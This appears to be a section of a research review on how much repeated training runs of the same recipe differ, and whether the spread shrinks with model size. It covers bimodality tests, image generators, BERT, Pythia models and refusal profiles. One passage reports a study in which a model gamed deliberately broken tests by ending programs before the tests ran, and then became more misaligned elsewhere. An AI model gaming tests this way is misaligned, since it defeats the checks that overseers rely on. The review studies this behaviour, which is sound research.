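A run that lacks a behavior at the end of training may need more time. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched the saved checkpoints of the PolyPythias to find when each model learned a simple skill, such as completing a repeated string. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this. All ten models with 160 million parameters did, as did all ten with 410 million, and larger models learned earlier on average. A model's probability for the correct token stayed very low, then jumped between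 one checkpoint and the next.

They traced these jumps to attention patterns, which determine how much each attention head draws on each earlier token. They copied the patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint just after a jump into the one just before it. This recovered most of the improvement without changing the earlier checkpoint's weights. For the repeated string, one important head had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token to copy.

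Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for useful patterns independently, so more heads make success more likely. If one suitable head were enough and each had a 10% chance of finding the pattern in time, 43% of models with 8 heads would fail, but only 3% of models with 32. R would fall about twentyfold. In this simplified picture, the failure rate falls exponentially with the number of heads, so a power law would describe R badly.

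If runs differ only in timing, the share of runs that show a behavior depends on training length as well as model size. Plotting the behavior against training steps for every run can reveal this, because late runs eventually catch up. There is less reason to expect runs to converge in the grammar experiment, since both rules fit the question examples equally well.

The Pythia evidence covers elementary skills, mostly with one prompt per skill. A check with several copying prompts included only models that solved them all, and seven of the ten 410M models qualified. Even ten successes out of ten are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence.

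### How to look for clusters

The first step is to plot every run at every size, with error bars for evaluation noise. The second is to fit the data with one normal distribution and with a mixture of two, then test whether the mixture improves the fit by more than chance would. The test is needed because the mixture has five parameters instead of two, so it always matches the data at least as well.

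Muratov and Gnedin (2010), in *Modeling the Metallicity Distribution of Globular Clusters*, describe a way to check this. The analyst draws many artificial datasets from the best single normal distribution, fits both models to each, and counts how often the two-distribution model improves the fit by at least as much as it does for the real data. When they applied this to the metal content of 148 star clusters in our galaxy, none of 1,000 artificial datasets matched the real improvement. They also require the two means to be more than two standard deviations apart, and for these clusters the separation was 3.4.

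They warn that this method tests whether the data are normal more than whether they have one peak. A skewed distribution can look like two clusters, and behavior rates near 0% are often skewed. Modeling the response counts directly, with the true rates on the log-odds scale, helps. Zhao and colleagues used another check, Hartigan's dip test, which compares the data with the best-fitting single-peaked distribution of any shape. But this test often misses real clusters in small samples, as *Handicap principle implies emergence of dimorphic mating displays* (2015) found with simulated data known to have two peaks.

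No test makes up for too few runs. In simulations by Wang, Wen and colleagues (2009), in *The Bimodality Index*, 50 observations were enough to detect only about half of the cases in which the clusters were three standard deviations apart. When the smaller cluster held 10% of the observations or fewer, the methods often missed it even with 100 observations and a wide gap. Their index is

BI = √(p(1 − p)) × |h₁ − h₀| / s,

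where s is the standard deviation within each cluster. Its square is the variance between clusters divided by the variance within them. They recommend a cutoff of 1.1, at which the gap between clusters accounts for 55% of the total variance.

If the data support two clusters, the experimenter should report each cluster's share of the runs, average rate and spread separately for each model size. The shares also need confidence intervals, since if three of ten runs are in one cluster, the 95% interval for its share is 7% to 65%. Fitting all sizes together can narrow these intervals, but only by assuming that the shares or average rates change smoothly with size.

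A rare cluster may not appear in the data at all. If its share is q, the chance that n independent runs all miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ:

| Share of runs | Chance of missing it with 3 runs | With 10 runs | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51% | 11% | 14 |
| 10% | 73% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 86% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 97% | 90% | 299 |

One such run does not establish a cluster, since it could be an isolated oddity. The experimenter needs 93 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least two from a cluster that contains 5% of runs.

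Unequal numbers of runs can also create a false trend. The example plan in the previous section has 60 runs at the smallest size and 8 at the largest. Suppose 5% of runs belonged to a second cluster at every size. The 60 small runs would almost certainly include at least one of them, but the 8 large runs would include none about two times in three, and the variance would then seem to shrink as size increased.

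### Failed runs

Some runs fail in a more ordinary way, because training becomes unstable and the model does poorly at its basic task. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained eight language models with the GPT-2 small architecture, varying only initialization and data order. Five reached perplexities between 19.0 and 19.7, and the others ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. Oskin excluded these three for poor quality before measuring how easily people could interpret any of the models.

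The published table still lists all eight models, so it shows the effect of excluding three runs. For the measure of how well a unit's weights identify the inputs that activate it, R calculated from the table is 0.0025 for the five good runs and 0.025 for all eight.

Including failed runs in the analysis can hide self-averaging. Suppose the flattery rate averages 20% across successful runs, and its standard deviation falls from 2 percentage points in small models to 1 in large ones. R for these runs then falls fourfold, from 0.01 to 0.0025. But if one run in 20 at each size fails and produces only gibberish, so its flattery rate is zero, R for all runs falls only from 0.063 to 0.055.

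Dropping runs after seeing the results can have the opposite effect, especially if the analyst examines the few expensive large runs most critically. *Where Have All the Rodents Gone?* studied a similar problem in medical research by simulating trials with 16 animals and a real treatment effect. Biased removal of three animals raised the share of trials that detected the effect from 37% to about 80% and greatly exaggerated its size.

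Even an exclusion rule fixed in advance can bias the result if failure is related to the behavior. *Designing, conducting, and reporting reproducible animal experiments* gives the example of a stroke treatment that kills the animals with the most brain damage, which makes it look beneficial when only survivors are measured. Similarly, if runs in one behavioral cluster were more likely to become unstable, and instability grew more common with size, excluding failed runs would remove more of that cluster from the results for large models.

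One reasonable rule is to count a run as failed if its training loss, averaged over the last 1% of steps, is more than 0.05 nats above the median for its size. The median works better than the mean because a few very bad runs hardly affect it. Oskin reports validation perplexity, whose logarithm is a loss in nats, and applying the rule to those losses excludes the same three models. The worst of the five good runs is 0.014 nats above the median, and the best of the failed runs is 0.11 nats above it. The right threshold will depend on the training recipe, so the experimenter should set it from pilot runs, publish it before testing any model for the disposition, and use it at every size.

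The rule should define a second analysis that leaves out runs with a poor final loss, to describe the models a developer might release. The main analysis keeps those runs, as in the example plan, because it describes everything the recipe produces. The results should also include the share of failed runs at each size, since that share is an outcome of the recipe too.

A rule based on pretraining loss may not remove behavioral clusters. Zhao and colleagues found that training loss across 80 seeds formed a single smooth peak even though loss on MMLU questions was clustered.

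Reward in reinforcement learning is a much riskier criterion for excluding runs. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B, a language model from Meta, on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. Correct programs failed these tests, but the model could pass by cheating, for instance by ending the program before the tests ran. Some runs learned to cheat, and only those became more misaligned in unrelated situations. Excluding runs with low reward would have removed the ones that never learned to cheat.

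### Random seeds and deliberate changes

Even if nearly all seeds lead to the same outcome, a small deliberate change to training may lead to another. A commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* raised this objection. If only one in 10¹⁵ random starts led to a different kind of model, no seed test could find it, but a simple intervention might. The commenter's example was a toy network trained with a penalty on large weights for about the first 100 steps. The network kept a different decision boundary for at least 5,000 steps after the penalty ended.

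Another reader agreed that this could happen but would not call it path dependence, because the path makes no difference in ordinary training. This view is the relevant one for self-averaging, since a deliberate change creates a new recipe. But a laboratory rarely copies every detail of a published procedure, so it also needs to know how much small changes matter.

Inoculation prompting is a realistic example of such a change. The developer rewrites the training prompts to explicitly request or permit an unwanted behavior. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found in four settings that models trained this way learned less of the behavior. When Jose and Stastny added a short statement that cheating was acceptable, their models still cheated but had misalignment scores close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

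Without that statement, the five runs that learned to cheat had misalignment scores between 0.25 and 0.36. Jose and Stastny also tried first training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as acceptable. They had hoped this would prevent the misalignment, but the four resulting runs scored higher, between 0.37 and 0.55. The spread among the first five runs did not indicate how much this change would shift the scores.

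Deliberate changes sometimes affect results no more than changing the seed does. Jose and Stastny note that another team measured no benefit from inoculation prompts in the models it tested. In the Greek-reasoning experiment, Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that accuracy varied more across seeds than across any of the data or training changes they tried. They estimated that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 percentage points, would take about 11 seeds per version.

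Matching behavior can also hide lasting effects of training history. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, started pairs of image networks from identical weights, trained them on the same tasks in opposite orders, and then gave both the same further training. After 50,000 shared updates, their accuracy differed by only 0.18 percentage points on average, but their internal representations still reflected the order of the earlier tasks. Average accuracy does not show whether such networks would behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

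An experimenter can measure sensitivity to deliberate changes by choosing a few plausible variants of the recipe in advance, such as a reworded training prompt or a slightly different learning rate, and training several seeds of each at every size. The differences between variants may shrink more slowly than those between seeds, or not at all. These differences describe only the variants tested, because there is no natural distribution of small changes to sample from.

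### What a positive seed test permits

A seed test is positive if R falls with size, the runs form one cluster, and the spread within that cluster shrinks. A positive result supports a prediction about another run of the same recipe at a tested size, but only for the disposition as defined and the stated class of situations. The strength of the prediction depends on the number of runs. If 60 runs all belong to one cluster, any other cluster probably accounts for less than 5% of the recipe's runs. A developer who trained 20 more models could still have up to a 64% chance of getting at least one from such a cluster.

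That bound applies to runs chosen at random. If a developer trains many models and releases the one with the best benchmark score, that model may be more likely than a random run to come from the rare cluster, so it needs its own behavioral test.

A positive result also does not show whether the shared behavior is desirable, or whether another laboratory's version of the recipe will produce it. Extrapolating to larger models requires the further assumption that no new cluster appears. That assumption failed in the grammar experiment between three and six layers.

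## What repeated runs show about spread and model size

Several groups have used one recipe to train many models at each of several sizes, but mostly to study image quality, accuracy or next-word prediction rather than dispositions. Their results show no consistent trend with size. Relative spread rose with size in one family of image generators. As language models got larger, pretraining runs slowly became more alike, but fine-tuning runs became less alike.

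### Image generators

*The FID Lottery* is the largest of these experiments. For it, Dufour, Efros and Pérez trained several hundred image generators. They used SiT, a transformer that learns to turn random noise into photographs, in four sizes from S (about 33 million parameters) to XL (about 675 million). Their main measure was the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which is the distance between the numerical features an image classifier extracts from 50,000 generated images and those it extracts from a collection of real ones. A lower FID is better. Like a refusal rate, the FID condenses many outputs into one number per model, though it isn't a disposition.

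The main comparison used 25 models of the second size, B, each trained for 400,000 steps and scored on ten sets of generated images. The seed controlled the initialization, the data order and the random noise that this training method adds at every step. FID averaged 34.7, with a standard deviation of 0.438 between models and 0.137 between tests of the same model. Since each model's score is an average over ten tests, evaluation noise accounts for about 1% of the variance between models.

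They then trained all four sizes for 2 million steps. The relative spread, the standard deviation divided by the mean, is the square root of R.

| Model | Runs | Mean FID | Standard deviation | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 19 | 41.1 | 0.31 | 0.74% |
| B | 20 | 23.3 | 0.29 | 1.24% |
| L | 24 | 14.8 | 0.25 | 1.72% |
| XL | 25 | 14.5 | 0.20 | 1.42% |

Longer training didn't reduce the relative spread much either. Between 200,000 and 2 million steps, the standard deviation fell by a factor of 1.7 to 2.4, but the mean fell by nearly as much. Across all sizes and checkpoints, the relative spread stayed between 0.74% and 2.06%, with a median of 1.30%.

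A straight-line fit to the logarithms of the figures in the table gives a decay exponent of about −0.5 for R, with a standard error of 0.13, which means R rose with size. V fell roughly as N to the power of −0.26, but the squared mean fell faster. The rise in R may be partly an artifact, because Dufour and colleagues planned 25 runs per size and the figures for the two smallest sizes rest on 19 and 20. If the missing runs were outliers, leaving them out lowered the spread at those sizes. Even so, the results do not resemble the decay exponent of about 0.5 in parameter count that finite-width theory predicts.

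The runs showed no sign of separate clusters. The gap between the best and worst run was 3.1 to 5.0 standard deviations, compared with the 3.5 to 3.9 typical of a normal distribution. A relative spread of 1% to 2% can still matter in practice. The best XL run reached the worst XL run's final score in about half of the 2 million steps.

### Sources of the spread

Dufour and colleagues separated the sources by training 24 or 25 more B models per condition and varying one source at a time. The last column of the table, calculated from their standard deviations, gives each condition's variance as a share of the variance when all sources vary.

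| What varied | Standard deviation of FID | Share of full variance |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.438 | 100% |
| Training noise | 0.336 | 59% |
| Initialization | 0.294 | 45% |
| Data order | 0.221 | 25% |
| Hardware only | 0.047 | 1% |

The three seeded sources add up to 129% of the variance. Their combined standard deviation is 0.50, 14% more than the observed 0.438. The excess comes from interactions between the sources, which make up between 15% and 29% of the total variance.

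A crossed experiment suggests a larger share for interactions. It combined 10 initializations with 15 pairings of data order and training noise. Rankings of the initializations under different pairings had an average correlation of only 0.36, and the initialization with the best average came first in just 5 of the 15 pairings. The pairings had no consistent ranking. Taken at face value, these figures imply that interactions account for more than half of the variance. The two estimates are compatible only because both are rough. With 25 runs per condition, the true share for initialization alone could be anywhere from about 20% to 100%.

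The hardware result is much clearer. In 24 reruns with every seed fixed, the final weights still differed by 5% to 6% of their overall size, so these were different networks. Yet the standard deviation of FID fell from 0.438 to 0.047, and nearly two-thirds of the remaining variance was evaluation noise. Rounding errors had far less effect here than in Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers, where they produced almost as much variation as new seeds.

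### Does fresh noise explain the trend?

Dufour and colleagues attribute the persistent spread to the training noise. The noise is redrawn for every batch, so they think neither longer training nor a wider network averages it out.

The evidence for this is thin. The sources were separated at only one model size and one training length, so nobody knows whether the contribution of training noise stays constant as models grow. It is also uncertain whether training noise contributes more than initialization. Its variance is 1.3 times as large, but with 25 runs in each condition, the ratio would have to be about 2 to be significant at the 5% level.

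Other measures of the same networks count against the explanation. Precision is the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and coverage is the share of real images that have a generated image close by. Training noise was the largest single source of spread in both, as it was for FID. But from S to XL, the median relative spread fell from 0.64% to 0.30% for precision and from 0.83% to 0.21% for coverage, so R fell by factors of about 4.6 and 16. If fresh noise kept all runs equally far apart at every size, the relative spread of these measures should not have shrunk.

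A simpler explanation for at least part of the contrast is that FID falls toward zero as generators improve, while precision and coverage rise away from it. Dividing by the squared mean therefore tends to raise the relative spread of FID and lower that of precision and coverage. The same effect occurs with compliance and refusal rates, since one rises as the other falls. Relative spread also rose with model size, from 0.57% to 1.43%, for a second version of FID computed with a different feature extractor.

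Noise at each training step does affect the spread. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, five runs of a 50-million-parameter language model varied up to three times as much with a high learning rate or small batches, both of which make steps noisier. But random batches add fresh noise to nearly all training, including that of language models whose predictions converge with size. A direct test would vary only the training noise at S and at XL. If the explanation is right, the relative spread from that noise alone should be about the same at both sizes.

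The recall results show why the correction for evaluation noise matters. The standard deviation of recall among the 25 B models was 0.0012, but the noise left after averaging ten tests was 0.0014. The corrected variance is slightly negative, so these runs give no evidence of a real difference in recall.

### Answers to individual questions

The older BERT experiment by Zhong and colleagues used ten pretraining runs and 50 fine-tuned models per size. It measured average accuracy and agreement on individual questions. The main task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which tests accuracy rather than a disposition. In the table, disagreement is the share of questions on which two models of the same size differ. Models with different pretraining seeds were also fine-tuned separately.

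| | Mini | Small | Medium | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, same pretraining | 7.2% | 7.2% | 8.0% | 8.5% | 8.6% |
| Disagreement, different pretraining | 10.7% | 10.7% | 10.7% | 10.6% | 10.1% |
| Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

These percentages are about twice the variances per question reported earlier, because two independent runs that are each right with probability p differ with probability 2p(1 − p). The total variance per question fell only from 0.053 for BERT-Mini to 0.050 for BERT-Large, which has roughly 30 times as many parameters. If this decline followed a power law in the number of parameters, its exponent would be about 0.02.

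Overall accuracy, by contrast, hardly varied between runs at any model size, and the limited number of test questions can explain all of the variation. If runs differed independently on each of the test's about 9,800 questions, with a variance of 0.05 per question, their accuracy would have a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The observed standard deviations were 0.2 and 0.3 points. So there is no sign that some of these runs were truly more accurate than others, even though any two disagreed on a tenth of the questions.

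Accuracy also limits how much runs can disagree, since models that are always right always agree. BERT-Large answered about 16% of questions wrongly and BERT-Mini about 26%, so disagreement rose with model size relative to errors, even where it fell in absolute terms. Zhong and colleagues allowed for this by comparing questions with the same average error. On the main task, pretraining variance still fell with size. On other tasks the model sizes ranked differently by pretraining variance, although BERT-Large always had less than BERT-Base. The increase in fine-tuning variance with size generally held across tasks.

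### Next-word predictions

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, tracked how much models trained from different seeds disagreed over the course of training. They used five of the ten PolyPythias seeds at each size from 14 to 410 million parameters and compared the models' predictions on 4,662 tokens of text. They measured disagreement by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if two models give every possible next token the same probability and grows the more the probabilities differ.

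The divergence went through four phases. For about the first 16 steps it barely changed, because all the models still gave nearly equal probability to every token. By step 256 the models had become much more alike, since all of them had learned how common each token is and little else. They then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, as they began to use context in different ways. After that they slowly converged again, with larger models converging faster. The smallest ones hardly converged, and ended training about as far apart as they had started.

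This sequence matters when choosing checkpoints. At step 256 the runs agree because they have learned so little, and over the next 2,000 steps their predictions become more accurate but less alike. A model that behaves the same way in every run may not have learned the behavior yet. The late convergence is hard to attribute to learning alone, because the learning rate was falling at the same time.

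Runs came to agree on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the", but on rare tokens they ended training further apart than they were at initialization. Jordan's image classifiers likewise differed most on unfamiliar pictures. If dispositions follow the same pattern, large models might agree on everyday requests and still differ on unusual ones.

The slow decline in next-token disagreement that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured is consistent with this and extends to larger models. One of their model families, Delphi, reaches 9.7 billion parameters, with three seeds per comparison. Its training data grows with model size, from 1.2 billion to 160 billion tokens, so its trend combines the effects of model size and data.

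*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) reports a divergence of about 0.1 bits per byte of text between fully trained 410-million-parameter runs with different seeds. Pythia models of different sizes, from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, were 0.15 to 1.7 apart. The median divergence between a model and its fine-tuned version was 0.40 across 66 pairs, though fine-tuning is a deliberate change and the models came from many families. A new pretraining seed thus changes a model's predictions less than a typical fine-tuning does.

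### Stable averages and outlier runs

Van der Wal and colleagues tested all ten PolyPythias seeds at each model size on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. Average accuracy was similar across seeds, except for two runs, and rose with size on the tasks the models could do. On four of the benchmarks, models of every size scored close to chance, so similar accuracy across seeds means little there.

Agreement on individual answers was only moderate. Van der Wal and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000 and settled around 0.5 from step 10,000 on. If two models would agree on 25% of questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the early peak arose because all the models began with the same wrong default answers, which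 fits the early agreement that Fehlauer and colleagues found.

They also trained small classifiers to read linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from the models' internal activity. This information developed along similar curves at every model size, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 between sizes. Any two curves that rise and then level off will correlate strongly, so these high values are weaker evidence of similarity than they appear.

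The tests closest to dispositions measured gender bias, such as how often a model prefers a male word or a stereotyped sentence. Scores on these tests varied widely between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues think the tests are unreliable, because they have too few items or poorly written ones, and that the models' biases may not really differ.

Two of the fifty runs, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters, were clear outliers. Their training loss spiked and their accuracy dropped. To trace the problem, the team summarized the weights at each checkpoint with a set of statistics and fitted a hidden Markov model, which assigns every checkpoint to one of five states. Normal runs passed through the states in order, while the two outliers skipped one and later fell back to earlier ones. The outliers departed from the usual sequence long before their scores fell. However, the final score could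 not be predicted reliably until at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps were complete, too late to save much compute.

Both outliers occurred at the largest size. If all fifty runs had been equally likely to fail, the chance of this would be about 4%, which is weak evidence that instability grows with size in this recipe. But two failures in ten runs are compatible with a true failure rate from 3% to 56%.

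The choice of seeds can therefore affect a size trend. Kishino and colleagues excluded both outliers. Fehlauer and colleagues used seeds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 at every size, so four of their ten pairs at 410 million parameters include an outlier. This probably made the largest models look less alike than they would have with only normal runs, so the advantage of larger models may be greater than Fehlauer and colleagues measured.

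### Loss and benchmark scores in other models

Average loss varies very little between runs, even in fairly large models. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) trained two Nvidia language models, Nemotron-H 8B and Nemotron 3 Nano, three times each on 1 trillion tokens. Each model's final loss differed by at most 0.06% between runs. Three runs can easily understate the spread, as the paper acknowledges, but the training setup clearly determines the loss almost exactly.

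Whether that small spread shrinks with model size can depend on which loss is measured. *BERTology of Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) reports five runs at each size for BERT models trained on chemical structures, with new seeds for initialization and data sampling. From the smallest to the largest model, R fell about 17-fold for training loss but only about twofold for validation loss (both calculated from the published confidence intervals). With five runs per size, a decline must exceed 6.4-fold to be significant, so only the decline for training loss is clear.

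Benchmark scores vary more. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens with eight seeds and reported swings of 2% to 4% in accuracy. Eight normally distributed scores typically span 2.8 standard deviations, so a swing of 2 to 4 points suggests a standard deviation of roughly 0.7 to 1.4 points. Scores on HellaSwag and perplexity on Wikipedia text varied less. The swings may partly reflect short tests, since a variance of 0.1 per question would by itself give a standard deviation of 1 point on a 1,000-question test.

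The ten 7-billion-parameter runs by Madaan and colleagues had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points on ARC-C, which is in the same range. This doesn't show that the spread stays constant between 1.3 and 7 billion parameters, because the training data, training length and benchmarks all differed.

### Why the trends differ

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing averages with individual items. Unrelated changes in answers cancel in an average at any model size, so a stable average in a large model is not evidence that size made it stable. The effect of size is easier to see in individual items, where agreement improves slowly as models get larger.

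The stage of training matters too. The image generators and the PolyPythias were trained from scratch, so their spread reflects only the randomness of pretraining. The BERT models were also fine-tuned, and disagreement between fine-tuning runs rose with model size while the variance from pretraining fell. A chatbot's refusals and flattery depend heavily on post-training, so the BERT result suggests that pretrained models may not show how the spread in those behaviors changes with size. It doesn't show that the spread in chatbots grows, though, because fine-tuning BERT to classify sentences is very different from turning a language model into an assistant.

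Relative and absolute spread can also move in opposite directions, as they did for FID. This is less of a problem for language-model loss, which can't approach zero because text is partly unpredictable. KL divergence isn't divided by a mean, so its decline with model size is a decline in absolute disagreement. For a rare disposition such as compliance with harmful requests, the mean can fall a long way, and the choice between relative and absolute spread will matter as much as it did for the image generators.

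### Sizes that remain untested

The table compares the coverage of the main experiments.

| Experiment | Parameters | Runs per size | What varied | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The FID Lottery* | 33M–675M | 19–25 | Initialization, data order, training noise | Image quality |
| Zhong and colleagues | 11M–340M | 10 × 5 | Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy, answers |
| van der Wal and colleagues | 14M–410M | 10 | Pretraining seed | Accuracy, answers, gender bias |
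| *Physics of Language Models* | 1.3B | 8 | Initialization, with or without data order | Accuracy |
| Madaan and colleagues | 7B | 10 | Initialization | Accuracy |

None of the language-model series that cover several sizes has more than three runs per size above 410 million parameters. DataDecide (Magnusson and colleagues) has three per size up to about 1 billion, and Delphi has three up to 9.7 billion. Three runs are enough to average disagreement over thousands of tokens, but they give a poor estimate of the variance of a single rate. The sets with more runs, at 1.3 and 7 billion parameters, cover one size each, so they can't show a trend with size. Yamaguchi and colleagues also cover only one size, with three runs at 3 billion parameters whose baseline scores on a grammar test spanned 1.6 points.

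Dispositions have been studied even less. The gender-bias tests used models with at most 410 million parameters and no post-training. Chang and colleagues measured refusal after post-training at three sizes, the largest with about 1 billion parameters. None of these experiments repeated both pretraining and post-training at several sizes above 1 billion.

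## What repeated runs show about refusal, bias and misalignment

The most thorough test of a disposition across pretraining runs is the refusal experiment by Chang and colleagues. They started with 75 base models from DataDecide, three from each of 25 data recipes. Each model has about 1 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. They gave every base model the same safety training twice, with different post-training seeds, which produced 150 models. Each of these answered 3,212 prompts that it should refuse, 20 times per prompt, and a judge model classified which responses were refusals.

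### Which prompts a model refuses

The main measure was the correlation between two models' refusal profiles, corrected for the noise of having only 20 responses per prompt.

| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.984 | 0.982 to 0.985 |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 0.804 to 0.817 |
| Neither | 0.779 | 0.766 to 0.788 |

A new post-training seed hardly changes a model's profile, but a new pretraining run changes it a good deal. Switching to another data recipe as well adds little further change. This order held in all 25 recipes and doesn't seem to depend on the safety data. When Chang and colleagues retrained three of the base models with different safety data, the correlation between profiles was 0.178 lower across pretraining runs than across post-training seeds, compared with 0.175 lower for the same base models with the original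 data.

Even unrelated models correlate at 0.779, because some prompts are easier than others for every model to refuse. The differences are clearer on the prompts that a model fails to refuse at least nine times in ten. A second model from the same base model also failed that often on 75% of those prompts, compared with 61% for a model from another run of the same recipe and 59% for one from another recipe.

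The profiles are distinctive enough to identify a pretraining run. Chang and colleagues took one post-trained version of each of 75 base models and looked for the most similar profile among all the other versions. They found the right base model every time, and 98% of the time with only 50 random prompts. A similar test identified the correct data recipe in 24 of 50 cases.

### How often a model refuses

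The ranking is different for the average refusal rate, where the data recipe accounts for the largest share of the variance between models. The table compares these shares with the profile shares calculated from the correlations above.

| Source | Share of variance in average rate (95% interval) | Share of differences between profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% (12% to 70%) | 14% |
| Base model | 32% (16% to 59%) | 78% |
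| Post-training seed | 19% (11% to 37%) | 7% |

The percentages in the last column assume that a model's rate on a prompt is the sum of how hard the prompt is for all models and the effects of the recipe, the pretraining run and the post-training seed on that prompt. If every model's rates have the same variance across prompts, the correlation between two models is the share of that variance due to the terms they share. The recipe then contributes 0.811 − 0.779 = 0.032, the pretraining run 0.984 − 0.811 = 0.173, and the post-training seed 1 − 0.984 = 0.016. Dividing each contribution by the sum of the three gives the percentages.

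The two rankings differ because correlation ignores the average level. A recipe that lowers refusal by 4 points on every prompt changes the average but not the profile's shape. A pretraining run that raises refusal on half the prompts and lowers it equally on the other half changes the shape but not the average. Recipes seem to affect the average more, while pretraining runs seem to affect the shape more.

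The shifts do not cancel completely, though. If true rates have a standard deviation of 30 points across prompts, a new pretraining run would shift a typical prompt by about 12 points (30 times the square root of 0.173). If these shifts were independent, averaging over 3,212 prompts would reduce them to about 0.2 points. The actual standard deviation between base models of one recipe was 2.7 points, so some of each run's effect must be common to many prompts, and adding more prompts of the same kind would not remove it.

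In 23.4% of comparisons, ranking two recipes by the average refusal rate of one model each gave the opposite order to ranking them by all six models of each. The base model clearly matters more than the recipe for profiles, and the intervals in the table are wide enough that it could also matter more for the average.

As labeled by the judge, the share of responses that are not refusals has a mean of 52.8% and a standard deviation of 3.4 points across runs of one recipe, so R is about 0.004. However, the judge often fails to recognize refusals, and an audit with human labels lowered the mean to 27.8%. If the judge missed the same share of refusals in every run, about a third, the true standard deviation would be 5.3 points and R about 0.036, so the judge's errors would have hidden most of the relative spread.

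### Repeating the seed

Rerunning pretraining with the same seed recovers little of the original run's refusal profile. In the same-seed reruns described earlier, sharing a seed raised the correlation by only 0.030, and this may overstate the seed's contribution. Models built on the first rerun correlated at 0.839 with models from the original run and at 0.828 with models from the two runs that had other seeds, a difference of only 0.011 (interval 0.001 to 0.022).

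The advantage of sharing a seed also disappears on other prompts. On plainly worded harmful requests, the correlation between the original and the first rerun was 0.893, compared with 0.890 for different seeds. On harmless requests, it was 0.793, compared with 0.851 for different seeds. Chang and colleagues had made no prediction about these prompts, and they calculated all their intervals for reruns by resampling prompts instead of base models. The reversal on harmless requests therefore needs no explanation, but it makes a general benefit from sharing a seed less likely.

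In the earlier comparison of partial reruns, sharing only an initialization or only a data order brought no detectable benefit, with an interval of −0.008 to 0.006 for each effect. The two same-seed reruns used the same hardware and software but were not detectably more alike than the first rerun and the original, so a change of hardware and software doesn't explain this result.

In *The FID Lottery*, by contrast, fixing the image generators' seeds removed nearly all the variance in image quality. Publishing seeds may therefore help others reproduce image quality but not refusal behavior. The only reliable way to preserve a model's refusal profile is to keep its trained weights.

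### Refusal at three model sizes

Chang and colleagues repeated the comparison at two smaller model sizes with their main data recipe, using three base models per size and four post-training seeds per base model. The gap is the correlation between models that share a base model minus the correlation between models that share only the recipe.

| Parameters | Gap | 95% interval over prompts |
|---|---|---|
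| 150M | 0.204 | 0.189 to 0.218 |
| 300M | 0.211 | 0.198 to 0.224 |
| 1B | 0.171 | 0.160 to 0.183 |

A line fitted to the logarithms gives a decay exponent of about 0.10. An exponent of 0.5 would have reduced the gap from 0.204 to about 0.08, so the data are evidence against rapid convergence, but they don't show whether the gap shrinks slowly or not at all.

The main problem is that three base models are a small sample of a recipe's possible runs, and the intervals over prompts leave out this uncertainty. The 25 recipes at 1 billion parameters give a rough estimate of it. Their gaps ranged from 0.145 to 0.209, and the interval for their mean implies a standard deviation of about 9% of the gap. If the gap at each of the three sizes is uncertain by that much, the 95% interval for the exponent runs from about −0.03 to 0.23. This interval may be too wide, because some of the variation may come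 from real differences between recipes, or too narrow, because small models may vary more.

The models also span less than a sevenfold range of sizes, and the larger ones were trained on more data, so the trend can't be attributed to parameter count alone. Another training recipe might give a different exponent. The gap measures the run's effect relative to the spread of rates across prompts, so it differs from R. It could shrink because larger models distinguish more sharply between prompts, even if a new run still changed each rate by as many points. For the average refusal rate, three base models per size would leave V uncertain by a factor of more than a hundred.

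### Gender bias in BERT

Researchers had already seen stable accuracy alongside unstable behavior in BERT, a much older language model. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) released 25 copies of BERT that differed in initialization and data order. To test for gender bias, they trained five small classifiers on top of each copy to identify whom a pronoun refers to. Their bias score was the correlation between how strongly a model linked each of 60 occupations to a gender and the actual share of women and men in that occupation.

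Accuracy was 62.6%, plus or minus 1.2 points, but the bias score ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 across 25 pretraining seeds. Twenty-five normally distributed values typically span about 3.9 standard deviations, so the standard deviation was roughly 0.15. That is over a third of the mean, 0.42, and R is about 0.13. Classifier training caused some of the variation, but Sellam and colleagues attribute a large part to pretraining.

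Part of the spread could be specific to those 60 occupations. The limited test set mattered in one of the paper's comparisons, which tested whether randomly swapping gendered pronouns in all the pretraining data reduced bias more than a short extra round of training on the swapped data. The p-value was 0.005 when the analysis allowed only for the choice of seeds, which would have been reported as a clear effect. It was 0.053 when the analysis allowed only for the choice of occupations, and 0.132 when it allowed for both.

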